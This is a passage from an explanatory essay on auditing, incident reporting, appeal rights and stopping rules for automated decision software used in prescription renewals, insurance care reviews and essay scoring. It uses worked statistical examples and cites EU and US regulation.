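Audits also have to include cases the software handled alone. At the middle threshold in the example near the start, the software escalates 140 of 1,000 renewal requests and renews the other 860, including five unsafe ones. Physicians who read only the escalated requests will never see those five, so they can't calculate the software's sensitivity. If the software gets worse and renews ten unsafe requests instead of five, the physicians will see fewer unsafe cases and may conclude their patients are healthier.

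An auditor can find more errors by concentrating on renewals that the software nearly escalated. In the same example, 194 of the 860 renewals scored between 20 and 49, including four of the five unsafe ones. At those rates, 200 renewals from this band would contain about four errors, while 200 from all renewals would contain about one.

But checking only the doubtful cases would miss errors the software was confident about, which may be the most dangerous because nobody expects them. An audit should therefore include a random sample to measure the error rate and a separate targeted sample to find errors to fix. It should also leave out no category of case, as Texas does with essays that get an automatic zero.

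### Auditors and incident reports

The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals may have been scrupulous, but they worked for the company, which wanted good results. An independent auditor should choose the sample, see the original records and be free to publish the findings.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the experts who judge a device's answers should be independent of the device's maker and the language model's developer. According to Innolitics, the same would apply if the judge were a language model. An automated judge could check far more cases, but it might make the same mistakes as the model it checks, so people would still have to check a sample of its judgements.

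Insurers' software needs audits too. The AMA says it will press for regular audits of AI tools that review care. TechTarget reports that significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines could trigger an audit, in addition to a full yearly review. Linking audits to changes is sensible because a faulty update could otherwise go unnoticed for months until the next yearly review.

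Incident reports can reveal harms that are too rare for an audit to find. US device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to, but makers of exempt software don't have to report these. The EU's AI Act will usually give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone died, though medical devices will mostly stay under existing EU device rules.

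All these duties depend on someone connecting the injury with the software. A hospital can make this more likely by recording on each prescription whether software issued it, and by adding a question about software to its incident form. It can also collect reports of near misses, such as a renewal that a pharmacist stopped, because near misses are more common than injuries and often have the same causes.

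### Notice, reasons and a fresh decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example if the person gives explicit consent, and the rules for health data are stricter. Where the exception rests on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The US has no general federal equivalent.

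The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. In 2020 Ofqual argued that England's calculated grades were not automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. European regulators now expect the person involved to have real influence over the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipient relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, an insurer that ended care on the day a program predicted could not avoid the rule by having an employee sign the letter.

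An appeal can work only if the person affected gets notice in time. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home care needs to learn that software was involved, and how to object, before she has to leave. A student needs to hear about a doubtful mark before universities fill their places. California's SB 1120 requires insurers to disclose some information, but a disclosure buried in a long policy document does not give patients useful notice.

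She also needs reasons specific to her case. She can't do much to dispute "the system found that the treatment was not necessary", but if the reason is "your record contains no physiotherapy report since March", she knows what to send. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that an organisation must explain understandably how it used a person's data to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The AMA wants US insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a denial.

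Finally, a new reviewer has to make the decision again from the beginning when someone appeals. The reviewer should read the essay or the medical record before seeing the machine's answer, and must have the power to change the result. Only confirming that the software ran correctly is not reconsidering the decision. If delay could cause harm, care should continue until the appeal is over.

### People who never complain

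Correcting errors only for people who appeal can make a system less fair. Suppose a scoring engine marks 500 essays too low, 250 from richer schools and 250 from poorer ones. In the richer schools 20% of the affected students appeal, compared with 2% in the poorer schools. If every appeal succeeds, 50 students in richer schools and five in poorer ones get the right mark. The errors were evenly split before the appeals, but afterwards 200 remain in richer schools and 245 in poorer ones.

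Fees, deadlines and language all affect who appeals. Some patients are too ill to appeal, and some die before they can. Many people never suspect a mistake, because a mark of 3 out of 6 or a denial letter looks normal. People are also unlikely to appeal against a mark that is too high or a scan that wrongly came back clear.

An organisation can reach these people by treating each successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. The Massachusetts contractor did this after the teacher in Lowell questioned her students' scores. If a patient wins an appeal because the software overlooked a type of document, the insurer should search for every other denial where the software overlooked that type of document. To do this, the insurer needs logs detailed enough to find those cases and current contact details for the patients.

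### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will make an organisation pause or withdraw a system. Without one, the people who bought the software have to decide after something has gone wrong, when they have a reason to wait for more evidence.

Suppose a health service expects 0.5% of prescription renewals to be wrong and audits 2,000 a month. It should find about ten errors, or about 20 if the true rate doubled. Treating 16 or more errors as an alarm would catch the doubling in about 84% of months. It would also give a false alarm in about 5% of months when nothing had changed, which adds up to a 45% chance of at least one in a year. The first alarm should therefore lead to a mild response, such as having a physician approve every renewal while auditors check a larger sample. Shutting down the whole service over a false alarm could make patients miss doses.

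The service should act on some errors after a single case. If the software renews a drug that is not on its list, a safeguard has failed, and the service should not wait for 15 more errors. Often the service can stop only the affected part, as Utah did when it removed flecainide.

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the software without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. The organisation also has to contact people whom a fault may already have affected. If the software missed a drug interaction for six weeks, pausing it does not help patients still taking the combination.

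Withdrawing the software also requires people who can take over its work. If software handles 860 of a clinic's 1,000 monthly renewal requests on its own, clinicians would need about 43 extra hours a month to take them over, at three minutes per request. A clinic that has already cut those hours will be under pressure to keep faulty software running. It can prepare by working without the software for a day a few times a year and counting how many renewals are left at the end of the day.
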